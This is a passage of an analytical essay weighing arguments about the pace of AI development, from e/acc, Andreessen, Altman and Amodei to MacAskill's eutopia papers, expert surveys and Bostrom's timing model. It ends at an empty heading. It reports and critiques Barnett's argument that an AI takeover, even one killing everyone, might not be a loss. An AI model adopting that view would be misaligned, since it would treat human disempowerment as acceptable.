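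1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to fall into arrangements that capture more energy and dissipate it. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed this as part of an explanation of how life began.
2. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism continue the process, because organisms, minds and firms that find more energy and use it well outlast those that don't.
3. Nobody can steer anything so complicated from the top. Regulators rely on crude models, information decays on its way up to them, and corruption at the top damages everything below.
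4. People should therefore leave markets free to experiment, and should speed up the growth of larger and more intelligent civilisations.

To support experimenting, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. If half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, the average is two. Three quarters of the next generation then belong to the more fertile type, and the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two.

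This is a good argument for letting many firms try many things, and it partly resembles Popper's case against blueprints. But selection improves a population only if the other members survive each failure. If a thousand laboratories each run an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one experiment kills everyone is 63%.

Jezos and bayeslord promise a civilisation that spreads to the stars. They think it likely because physics favours it, and they think people should hurry because everyone should follow what the two call the "will of the universe". That last step is the weakest, because a physical tendency isn't good just because it exists. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. A tendency to dissipate energy doesn't guarantee the survival of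 any particular civilisation either, since a forest fire also dissipates energy.

It is also unclear whether humans would benefit from the promised future. "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" states that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future in which machines had replaced humanity could count as a success. But many people who adopted the e/acc label simply liked technology and expected AI to make their lives longer and better.

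*E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technology and capitalism "cannot be stopped". Like Marx's followers, accelerationists want to speed up a process they consider inevitable. Another of their slogans, "accelerate or die", which a critic attacks in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, ignores the option of slower progress.

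### Andreessen and the cost of slowing down

Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs AI companies, wrote the best-known statement of the accelerationist case, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since developed countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he says, lasting growth has to come from technology. He cites the Green Revolution as a response to hunger and vaccines as a response to pandemics, and concludes that more technology can solve any material problem.

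Andreessen then writes that slowing AI down "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The first claim is sound as far as it goes, since people die when a life-saving treatment arrives late. But a treatment that arrives early because its makers skipped the safety trials may also kill people, and anyone who calls deaths from delay murder has to give these deaths at least as much weight. Andreessen doesn't estimate how many people would die in either case. He lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of what he calls a campaign to demoralise society, but doesn't answer the arguments behind them.

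Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture only about 2% of the value of their inventions, with the rest going to everyone else. This is a good reason to welcome inventors. But a company that receives a small share of the benefits would also bear only a small share of the damage from a catastrophe, so it has too little reason to be careful.

Andreessen denies being a utopian. One of his headings is "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", and he counts More's *Utopia* among his enemies because he thinks people should test ideas and improve things at the margin. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has a point, since Andreessen also wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" and make all physical goods as cheap as pencils. Andreessen's preference for testing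 and gradual improvement also fits badly with rushing, because people who test ideas have to wait for the results.

### The record of past technology

Andreessen's optimism rests mainly on an impressive historical record. In 1800, about four in ten children died before their fifth birthday, and today fewer than one in twenty-five do. Fear of a technology has also sometimes done more harm than the technology itself, and nuclear power is Andreessen's best example. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels, many times the number its accidents have caused. Governments would probably have saved many more lives if fear had not kept them from building more reactors.

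All this supports a presumption in favour of new technology, but it supports speed less strongly, because people who slowed things down helped produce the good results. Drug trials delay every medicine, even those that work, but they keep dangerous ones off the market. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

The averages also obscure the harm done to some groups. European ships and guns did not improve life for the people Europeans enslaved or drove off their land, and modern farming has been a disaster for chickens. Technology has mostly served whoever controlled it. So far, some group of humans has always had that control, but this might change after superintelligence.

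A more basic problem is that a record like this could never include the event that matters most, human extinction, because nobody would be left to draw lessons from it. A run of successes also can't rule out a large risk. If humanity had faced twenty technologies that each had a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would still have had a 12% chance of surviving them all. And it has faced very few that could have killed everyone, perhaps only nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so the relevant record is short.

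*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) is a physicist's attempt to decide whether he should keep doing science. Nielsen asks whether people will one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but even experts can fail to foresee such discoveries. An American admiral with expertise in explosives was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, and without modern physics, the idea that pushing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city does sound absurd.

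The danger of a discovery depends partly on how people have already prepared for it. A pathogen that would devastate one population, for example, may be harmless to another with immunity. A superintelligence that sped up all discovery could therefore be dangerous even if it obeyed its owners perfectly, because dangerous recipes might arrive before the defences against them. Nielsen thinks such recipes probably exist but doesn't try to prove it, because people didn't need a superintelligence to find any danger they can describe in detail today, and careful people won't publish the details. These are fair reasons, but they also make his hypothesis very hard to test.

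### Altman's confidence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was less theoretical and more confident. In *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. (Three thousand days would run to late 2032.) He added that it might take longer, "but I'm confident we'll get there" (quoted in Fox Business, *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*). He opened *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, June 2025) by saying that the takeoff had started, and wrote that the least likely part of the work was already done.

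He is confident that superintelligence will arrive, but he says that for it to turn out well, people should first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely. In 2024 he also argued that unless people build enough chips and power plants, AI will be scarce and will mostly serve the rich. This is a reason to quickly build the capacity to run AI rather than to quickly train more powerful systems, though in practice the same data centres do both.

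Altman takes some comfort from how normal life has remained so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that by default everything will be "not fine". Whoever is right, the calm so far is poor evidence that it will last. If AI's effect on the world doubled every year for ten years, half of the total change would come in the tenth year. In July 2026, Altman said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

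### *Machines of Loving Grace*

The most careful account of the promise is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. (Karnofsky, who had credited Amodei with shaping his ideas, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.) Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what it could achieve in five to ten years if everything goes right.

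He doesn't think advanced AI would transform the world in days. Even with plenty of intelligence, shortages of other things would limit progress, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some questions need data that nobody has. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, people are slow to change their laws and habits, and the laws of physics can't be broken.

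In biology, though, Amodei thinks a shortage of intelligence often limits progress. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or observe cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Many of these discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century".

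He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because some experiments take a fixed time and have to be done one after another. If a tenth of a project's time goes to waiting for cells to grow or animals to age, even unlimited intelligence could speed the project up at most tenfold. He argues that clinical trials are less of an obstacle than they look, since many are long only because the drugs barely work. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works.

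Amodei's predictions for those years include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Two of these go beyond a century of normal progress, the yardstick he uses himself. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, but largely because fewer children died. As he acknowledges, doubling it again would mean slowing ageing itself, and nobody could be sure within ten years that it had worked.

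He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on institutions, and corruption is hard to fix with intelligence. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, twice what the fastest-growing East Asian economies managed. He thinks this would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level in five to ten years. That timeline is optimistic even if the growth happens. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, which is close to China's level. Adjusting for population growth of 2.5% a year lowers the ten-year figure to about $9,700.

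He does not expect AI to bring peace or democracy by itself. Both sides of a conflict can use it, and it is well suited to propaganda and surveillance. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He also does not know how people would earn a living once AI could do everything more cheaply. He expects human work to stay valuable for a while. After that, he thinks society will need a new kind of economy that nobody has yet designed.

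Very little of this is an argument for building AI sooner. Amodei's clock starts when powerful AI exists, whenever that is. Building it a year later would delay the cures by slightly less than a year, because human scientists would keep working in the meantime. (At ten times normal speed, a century of progress takes 10 years. If AI comes a year late and people complete one year of that progress while they wait, it takes 10.9.)

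His explicit case for haste is about rivals. He wants a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries until it has a clear lead, then share the benefits with countries that support it. This is Karnofsky's competition frame. The plan works only if the coalition uses its lead well and its rivals accept the offer instead of racing harder.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei argues that market forces will probably deliver AI and many of its benefits anyway, whereas people can still greatly change the risks. He sees this as a reason to work on safety rather than speed. In a footnote he adds that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. He put more weight on the dangers in a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and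 political systems are mature enough for the power AI would bring (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Later that year he proposed slowing down.

### Barnett on whose future counts

*Astronomical Waste* argues that even a small cut in the risk of extinction outweighs years of lost benefits, which gave people who wanted to slow down an answer to all these promises. In 2025 Barnett argued that this answer doesn't carry over to AI. If an asteroid killed everyone, no civilisation would follow, but if AIs took over, even by killing everyone, they might build their own civilisation of minds whose lives went well. A utilitarian who counts all such minds equally can't treat this as the loss of the entire future.

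Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species. He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but says those people also lose if better medicine arrives late. He accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AIs would lack consciousness or would cause immense suffering, but he thinks advocates of a pause rarely make that case.

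The astronomical numbers cancel out only if an AI civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable as a human one. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and the AI civilisation would be 99% as good. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is then worth 1% of 1% of a billion years, or 100,000 years of delay. If the AI civilisation would be 1% better, the same calculation favours the takeover by 100,000 years. Barnett responds that nobody knows which is true, so people should suspend judgement and decide based on nearer effects. But this ignorance is a reason to wait and find out, because people who keep control can hand it over later but probably can't get it back once they lose it.

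Several critics denied that the uncertainty is equal for future humans and AIs. They argued that each human generation shares genes and much of its culture with the one before, so it cares about many of the same things, while an AI might care about very few of them. Barnett replied that developers train AI on human data, so the AIs that actually get built won't be arbitrary alien minds. That is true, but a system can learn what people value without coming to value it.

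Other critics said openly that they prefer a human future. One argued that people alive today have inherited obligations to those before and after them, and have no right to trade away the influence of future generations. These critics accept Barnett's description but deny that it is a criticism. This is a reasonable moral position, but people who hold it can't also claim to be simply adding up everyone's wellbeing.

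Barnett doubts that most people care much about the species as such. He imagines offering them a choice between a century of utopia, after which everyone dies peacefully and aliens inherit the Earth, and two hellish years, after which a different set of humans takes over. Most would probably choose the utopia. But the choice is between a hundred good years and two terrible ones, so it shows only that people don't value the survival of the species above everything else.

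Barnett's case is stronger when it rests on benefits to people alive now, because nobody has to guess what an alien civilisation is worth. Those benefits don't automatically justify speed, though, since AI built hastily might kill the same people whom faster medical progress would save. One of his critics expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. Someone who accepts that estimate can count only living people, as Barnett suggests, and still want the pause.

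## 2024 to 2025: Why a very good future may be unlikely even if humanity survives

The argument about speed has mostly been about whether humanity will survive. If it does, people keep control of AI, and the cures and wealth Amodei described all arrive, most people would call the result a utopia. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), part of the series *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that such a future could still fall far short of what humanity could have achieved.

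### Scoring a future by gambles

Their scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They score other futures by comparing them with a gamble between those two outcomes. If someone would consider having a future for certain just as good as a 70% chance of the best feasible future and a 30% chance of extinction, that future scores 0.7. A mostly-great future scores at least 0.5, and a eutopia at least 0.9.

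By this measure, a future can be wonderful and still score badly. If a happy, peaceful world scores below 0.5, then a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than having that world for certain, because 60% of eutopia's 0.9 is 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they don't find this obvious. Someone could also accept this ranking and still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

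The scale assumes that any two futures can be compared. Someone who agrees with Berlin that the great human values conflict, and thinks no common measure can settle those conflicts, may be unable to assign a number to a free but unequal society.

### A happy world with one large mistake

Moorhouse and MacAskill test their claim on a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They choose among many cultures, bargain instead of fighting, and cause hardly any suffering to animals or digital minds, and nature has recovered. These people could still be making an enormous mistake without noticing, even though anyone who mainly wants people to live as they like would probably rate their world highly.

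Future people might be wrong about population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a civilisation that stays in one solar system misses almost all the value it could create, since humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and people create a trillion short, pleasant digital lives with a wellbeing of 5 each. The total view counts this as a gain of 5 trillion and the critical-level view as a loss of 5 trillion.

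Digital beings could come to outnumber biological people. If people own them, as they own software today, the beings might have much worse lives than they could have had, or die whenever an owner shuts them down. If they are given full rights instead, they could multiply fast enough to become most of the electorate, and their votes might displace human values, which would be a loss if those values have some special importance.

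Theories of wellbeing mostly agree in practice today, because health and money help people on almost any of them. They would disagree much more once people could design minds. A society that cared only about pleasure might fill the galaxy with blissful machines that have no knowledge or friendships. That society would have lost nearly everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. But if only pleasure matters, a society of scholars and friends would have wasted resources that could have supported far more of it.

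The first people to settle other star systems may claim almost all the resources that anyone will ever have. If the rule is first come, first served, they will go to whoever is quickest and most willing to grab them. Dividing them equally among everyone alive at the time would give many galaxies to people who would squander them or use them cruelly. Some environmentalists would want most of space left alone, which on other views would be the greatest waste.

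As evidence that such mistakes are normal, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or something comparably bad, often without seeing anything wrong. Religious conservatives, socialists and environmentalists all think today's world is making at least one huge mistake, though they disagree about which. This is good evidence that large moral errors are common, but weaker evidence that they would persist in a very rich society, because wealth can remove the motive for a wrong without changing anyone's beliefs. For example, cheap, tasty substitutes for meat might end factory farming even if nobody cared more about chickens.

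### Multiplying the factors

One mistake ruins a future only if the good things in it depend on one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill represent this by multiplying. Take three factors, such as the treatment of digital beings, the choice of population and the use of space, and suppose that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each averages a half, so the product averages

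**½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.**

The chance that the product exceeds a half is

**1 − ½ × (1 + ln 2 + (ln 2)² / 2) ≈ 3.3%.**

A future that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three factors has a respectable average of 0.63, but its product is only 0.08. With five factors, the expected value drops to about 0.03 and the chance of exceeding a half to about 1 in 1,300. (Strictly, the comparison should be with the best feasible future instead of a perfect 1. With five factors, the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs only 0.32, and the chance of that is about 0.6%.)

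These results change a great deal if the factors move together, or if people average them instead of multiplying:

| Three factors | Expected value | Chance of more than 0.5 | Chance of more than 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplied, independent | 0.125 | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.25 | 21% | 3.5% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.5 | 50% | 0.45% |
| Averaged, perfectly correlated | 0.5 | 50% | 10% |

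The factors seem likely to be somewhat correlated, because a society wise enough to treat digital beings well is probably wiser about other things too. Averaging the factors penalizes failure less, because a complete failure on one removes at most a third of the total.

The result also depends on assuming that each factor is as likely to be near 0 as near 1. If all three were between 0.8 and 1, their product would average 0.73 and never fall below 0.51, so every future would be mostly great. The product of ten such factors would average 0.35. So if most mistakes are mild, a very good future is hard to reach only when many separate things must go right, and nobody knows how many must.

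### Why most moral views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and fussy if it counts very few. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

Some views put no upper limit on how good things can get. According to "No Easy Eutopia", the most plausible of these make achievable value proportional to resources, so twice as many galaxies can hold twice as much good. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even a society that used all the galaxies could fall far short. If the best kind of life produces ten times as much value from the same energy as the next best, a universe full of the next best achieves a tenth of the possible value. Gaps like this are common in wealth and scientific citations, and perhaps also in experience. In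 one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

A limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference. The universe is probably vast and may contain many alien civilisations, so humanity can change only a tiny fraction of the total. Over so small a range, any smooth curve relating value to the amount of good in the universe is almost a straight line.

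A more promising idea is to limit the value that humanity itself can add. Suppose that common-sense utopia around a single star gets halfway to the limit. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars can then waste most of them and still come very close to the limit. But it will probably contain some misery. If we total the good and the bad separately, with limits of the same size on each, one miserable star system among the 10²² subtracts about half of the maximum value, so even a tiny proportion of suffering can prevent a very good future.

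A view that limits how good a future can be still makes a mostly-great future easy to reach if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this version has a bizarre result. If millions of happy galaxies exactly cancel out a million miserable ones, adding one happy star system turns a universe no better than extinction into a mostly-great future.

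That is a fair objection, but the unbounded view has an implication at least as strange. On that view, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This is the fanaticism that troubled Beckstead, and many people would rather accept the puzzle about cancelling galaxies.

Whether someone takes a bounded or unbounded view of value also affects how much risk they should accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. Suppose eutopia is worth 1, extinction 0 and dystopia −1. On a bounded view that values common-sense utopia at 0.8, the safe plan has the higher expected value, 0.77 against 0.60. On an unbounded view that values it at 0.0001, the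 ambitious plan does, with 0.60 against 0.05. But if dystopia has no lower limit and is worth −10,000, the ambitious plan's expected value falls to about −999. So someone who thinks eutopia is rare and precious could take this as a reason to gamble on it, unless they also give heavy weight to the worst outcomes.

### Survival and flourishing

The *Better Futures* series divides the value of the future into the chance that humanity survives this century and how well it flourishes if it does. With an 80% chance of survival and flourishing at 10% of the best feasible level, the expected value is

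**0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08.**

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the best possible value, and extinction has zero value. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfect flourishing, with the chance of survival unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

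People can't guarantee survival or make flourishing perfect, and the larger gap isn't necessarily easier to narrow. Raising survival from 80% to 88% adds 0.8 points, the same as raising flourishing from 10% to 11%. The comparison reverses on an easygoing moral view. If flourishing is already 90%, certain survival adds 18 points and perfect flourishing only 8.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this estimate to nearly 10%, then revised it to between 5% and 10%.

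### Hitting a narrow target

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people might aim at eutopia as engineers aimed at powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet powered flight is common because engineers worked towards it. If people aim at eutopia in the same way, it could be likely even if very few possible futures would qualify.

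One route to a very good future is for most people to work out what makes a future good and then want to bring it about. It is encouraging that people almost everywhere value health and wealth, and that most societies have turned against slavery. But health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so the agreement may break down once everybody has plenty and has to decide what to do with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

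Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long US government campaign against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many past reforms succeeded because the victims organised and protested. Chickens can't do that, and digital servants designed to enjoy servitude might never want to.

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but many people would ask them only how to get what they already want. Great wealth might leave people with more to give away, but billionaires so far give away only about $50 billion a year. That is 6% of the $800 billion a year that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

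Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against expecting agreement applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, they may be so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, nothing will lead people with different starting points to the same detailed conclusions. Even two people who thought that only pleasure mattered would need to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best. This part of the argument depends on only a narrow range of futures being very good, because on an easygoing view rough agreement would be enough.

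They put more hope in trade, which can work even if only a minority cares about doing good. A multimillionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, because their owners care less about them. In the same way, people who want a common-sense utopia could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a small group that wants to fill them with as much happiness as possible. Both sides would get nearly everything they wanted.

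Trade fails if both sides want every galaxy for different purposes, if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans what a minority prizes most. Threats could be even worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care hand over resources. If suffering weighs heavily, carrying out a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade the more likely route to a mostly-great future, but they don't conclude that such a future is likely.

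### Doubts about scale and about ideals

A person-affecting view removes much of the problem. Nobody is worse off because distant galaxies stay empty, so little is lost in a world where everyone is happy and free. The remaining mistakes are those that hurt someone who exists, such as mistreating digital beings, and they are more like problems people already know how to discuss.

Other critics object to using an ideal as the standard at all. Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. People don't need to know what a perfect society would look like to see that one with less hunger is better. The philosopher Gerald Gaus warned in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that we understand societies close to our own much better than distant ones, so pursuing a far-off ideal can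 mean giving up improvements we are sure of for a goal that is mostly guesswork.

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim to know what eutopia looks like, and warn that a society too anxious about moral error could become overbearing and paranoid. Their scale is more useful for seeing how much people might lose than for deciding what to do next.

### The first future within reach

Grace worries that haste means taking the first future within reach, a concern that doesn't depend on a blueprint. On the AI Impacts blog, she writes that people may be standing on "a rare plateau" from which they could climb very different hills. She expects events to unfold quite differently if the first AI with roughly human abilities is a brain emulation (a detailed software copy of someone's brain) than if it resembles GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT.

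The break-even rule for delay applies to the quality of the future as well as to survival. Suppose there is no risk of extinction, the good period ends a thousand years from now, and the first future we could reach has 10% of the value of the best feasible one. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises that figure to just over 10.1%. If the good period ends in a century, the delay has to raise it to 11.1%.

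The improvement also has to last, so the argument depends on lock-in, the fixing of institutions, values or power for so long that correcting them later becomes impossible or very hard. Most early choices don't have such lasting effects. A commenter on *The first future and the best future* gave the QWERTY keyboard as an exception, but economists dispute how much better the alternatives are, and even a bad keyboard layout does limited damage.

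Advanced AI could lock in far more important things. Institutions are hard to preserve today because dictators die, officials reinterpret old laws, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by AI could avoid these problems, because its owners could copy its goals exactly and keep backups. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could also make unbreakable contracts possible. Such contracts would help with moral trade, but they would also make bad bargains permanent.

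Another commenter asked how going slower produces more care, and said the history of technology showed no trade-off between speed and good outcomes. Someone replied that people with more time can find better designs, which is true if they spend the time looking. Another objection was that any authority strong enough to impose a delay might take away freedoms and become permanent, which would be the kind of lock-in Grace wants to avoid. Her argument therefore supports a delay only if people would use it to compare the hills and could end it afterwards.

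### What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The median respondent gave 10% to "extremely good" outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5% to "extremely bad" ones, such as human extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

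They also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). So researchers who knew the technology well were divided over speed, and only 5% chose "much slower" progress.

In the 2016 version of the survey, the median for extremely good outcomes was 20%, twice as high, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%. The average for extremely bad outcomes was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the group's 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

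The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. The organisers answer in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar results, with medians of 5% or 10%. The wording of any one question therefore probably doesn't explain the results, though all four could be slanted the same way.

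The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. It has found that the format of a question can change the answers enormously. In 2023, respondents gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5% when they answered in percentages, and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. Its newer surveys deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

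In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The next round, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. If AI progresses that quickly, experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

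The two scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes by 2030 as well as in speed, so these answers don't directly show that speed is dangerous. Someone could give the same answers if they thought powerful AI was equally dangerous whenever it arrived, but doubted that it would arrive this century in the slow scenario. Forecasters on both sides did say, though, that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

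The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on answers from June and July 2026, puts American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would together kill about 500,000 people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million. Yet forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 in most scenarios.

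Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people get used to improvements and then notice what is still missing, which would help explain flat ratings of life satisfaction. Flat ratings might also hide real progress, because people who rate their lives against the best life they can imagine may imagine a better one as the world improves.

None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of eutopia. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" could describe a future a thousandth as valuable as the best feasible one. The researchers who answered also know more about AI than about population ethics.

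### Long odds and speed

If the future is likely to fall far short of its potential, people have a lot of room to improve it. A future expected to reach 95% of its potential can become only about 5% more valuable, however long people wait, while one expected to reach 10% could become ten times as valuable. Waiting longer may or may not bring about any of that improvement.

People might be able to build powerful AI fairly soon and use it to cure diseases, but spend decades thinking before they settle the galaxy or grant anyone permanent authority. Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments apply mainly to choices like these last two, which can't be undone. But this plan would work only if whoever builds the AI first can control it and doesn't use it to make those choices alone. A race between rivals would make both conditions harder to meet.

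Many people alive today might not care how far the future falls short of the best feasible one. On an unbounded view, common-sense utopia may be worth only a ten-thousandth as much as that best future, but everyone in it would still have a free and happy life. Someone who mainly wants such a life for themselves and the people they love has little reason to wait for eutopia. They would want to slow down only if rushing also put common-sense utopia at risk.

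## 2026: The case for speed based on people alive today

People who mainly want a long, happy life for themselves and their families face a simpler choice than people planning for distant galaxies. They must weigh the danger that superintelligence kills them against the danger that they die before it arrives. *Astronomical Waste* described this tradeoff in 2003, but Bostrom didn't quantify it until early 2026, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

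### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and AI development to a risky operation. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which some critics of AI development use. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The patient could die during the operation or gain many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk and on whether a better surgeon may become available.

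The disease in this comparison stands for ageing and illness, which cause most of the world's 170,000 deaths a day. Nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless something changes. Bostrom replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

The comparison to surgery is a fair reminder that waiting also kills people. But a surgeon can usually quote a death rate from earlier patients, and nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Launching one would also put everyone's life at risk at once, while an operation risks only the patient's.

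Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he reckons, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone with that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

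**(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,**

which is true for any p below 97%.

That limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence is assumed to add. If it cured many diseases but did not stop ageing, and so added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If a successful launch instead had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, they could expect 176 years on average, and the limit would be 77%. With only a 1% chance, it would still be 25%. On this reasoning, even a reader who thinks radical life extension very unlikely would accept a one-in-five chance of everyone dying.

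### How long to wait

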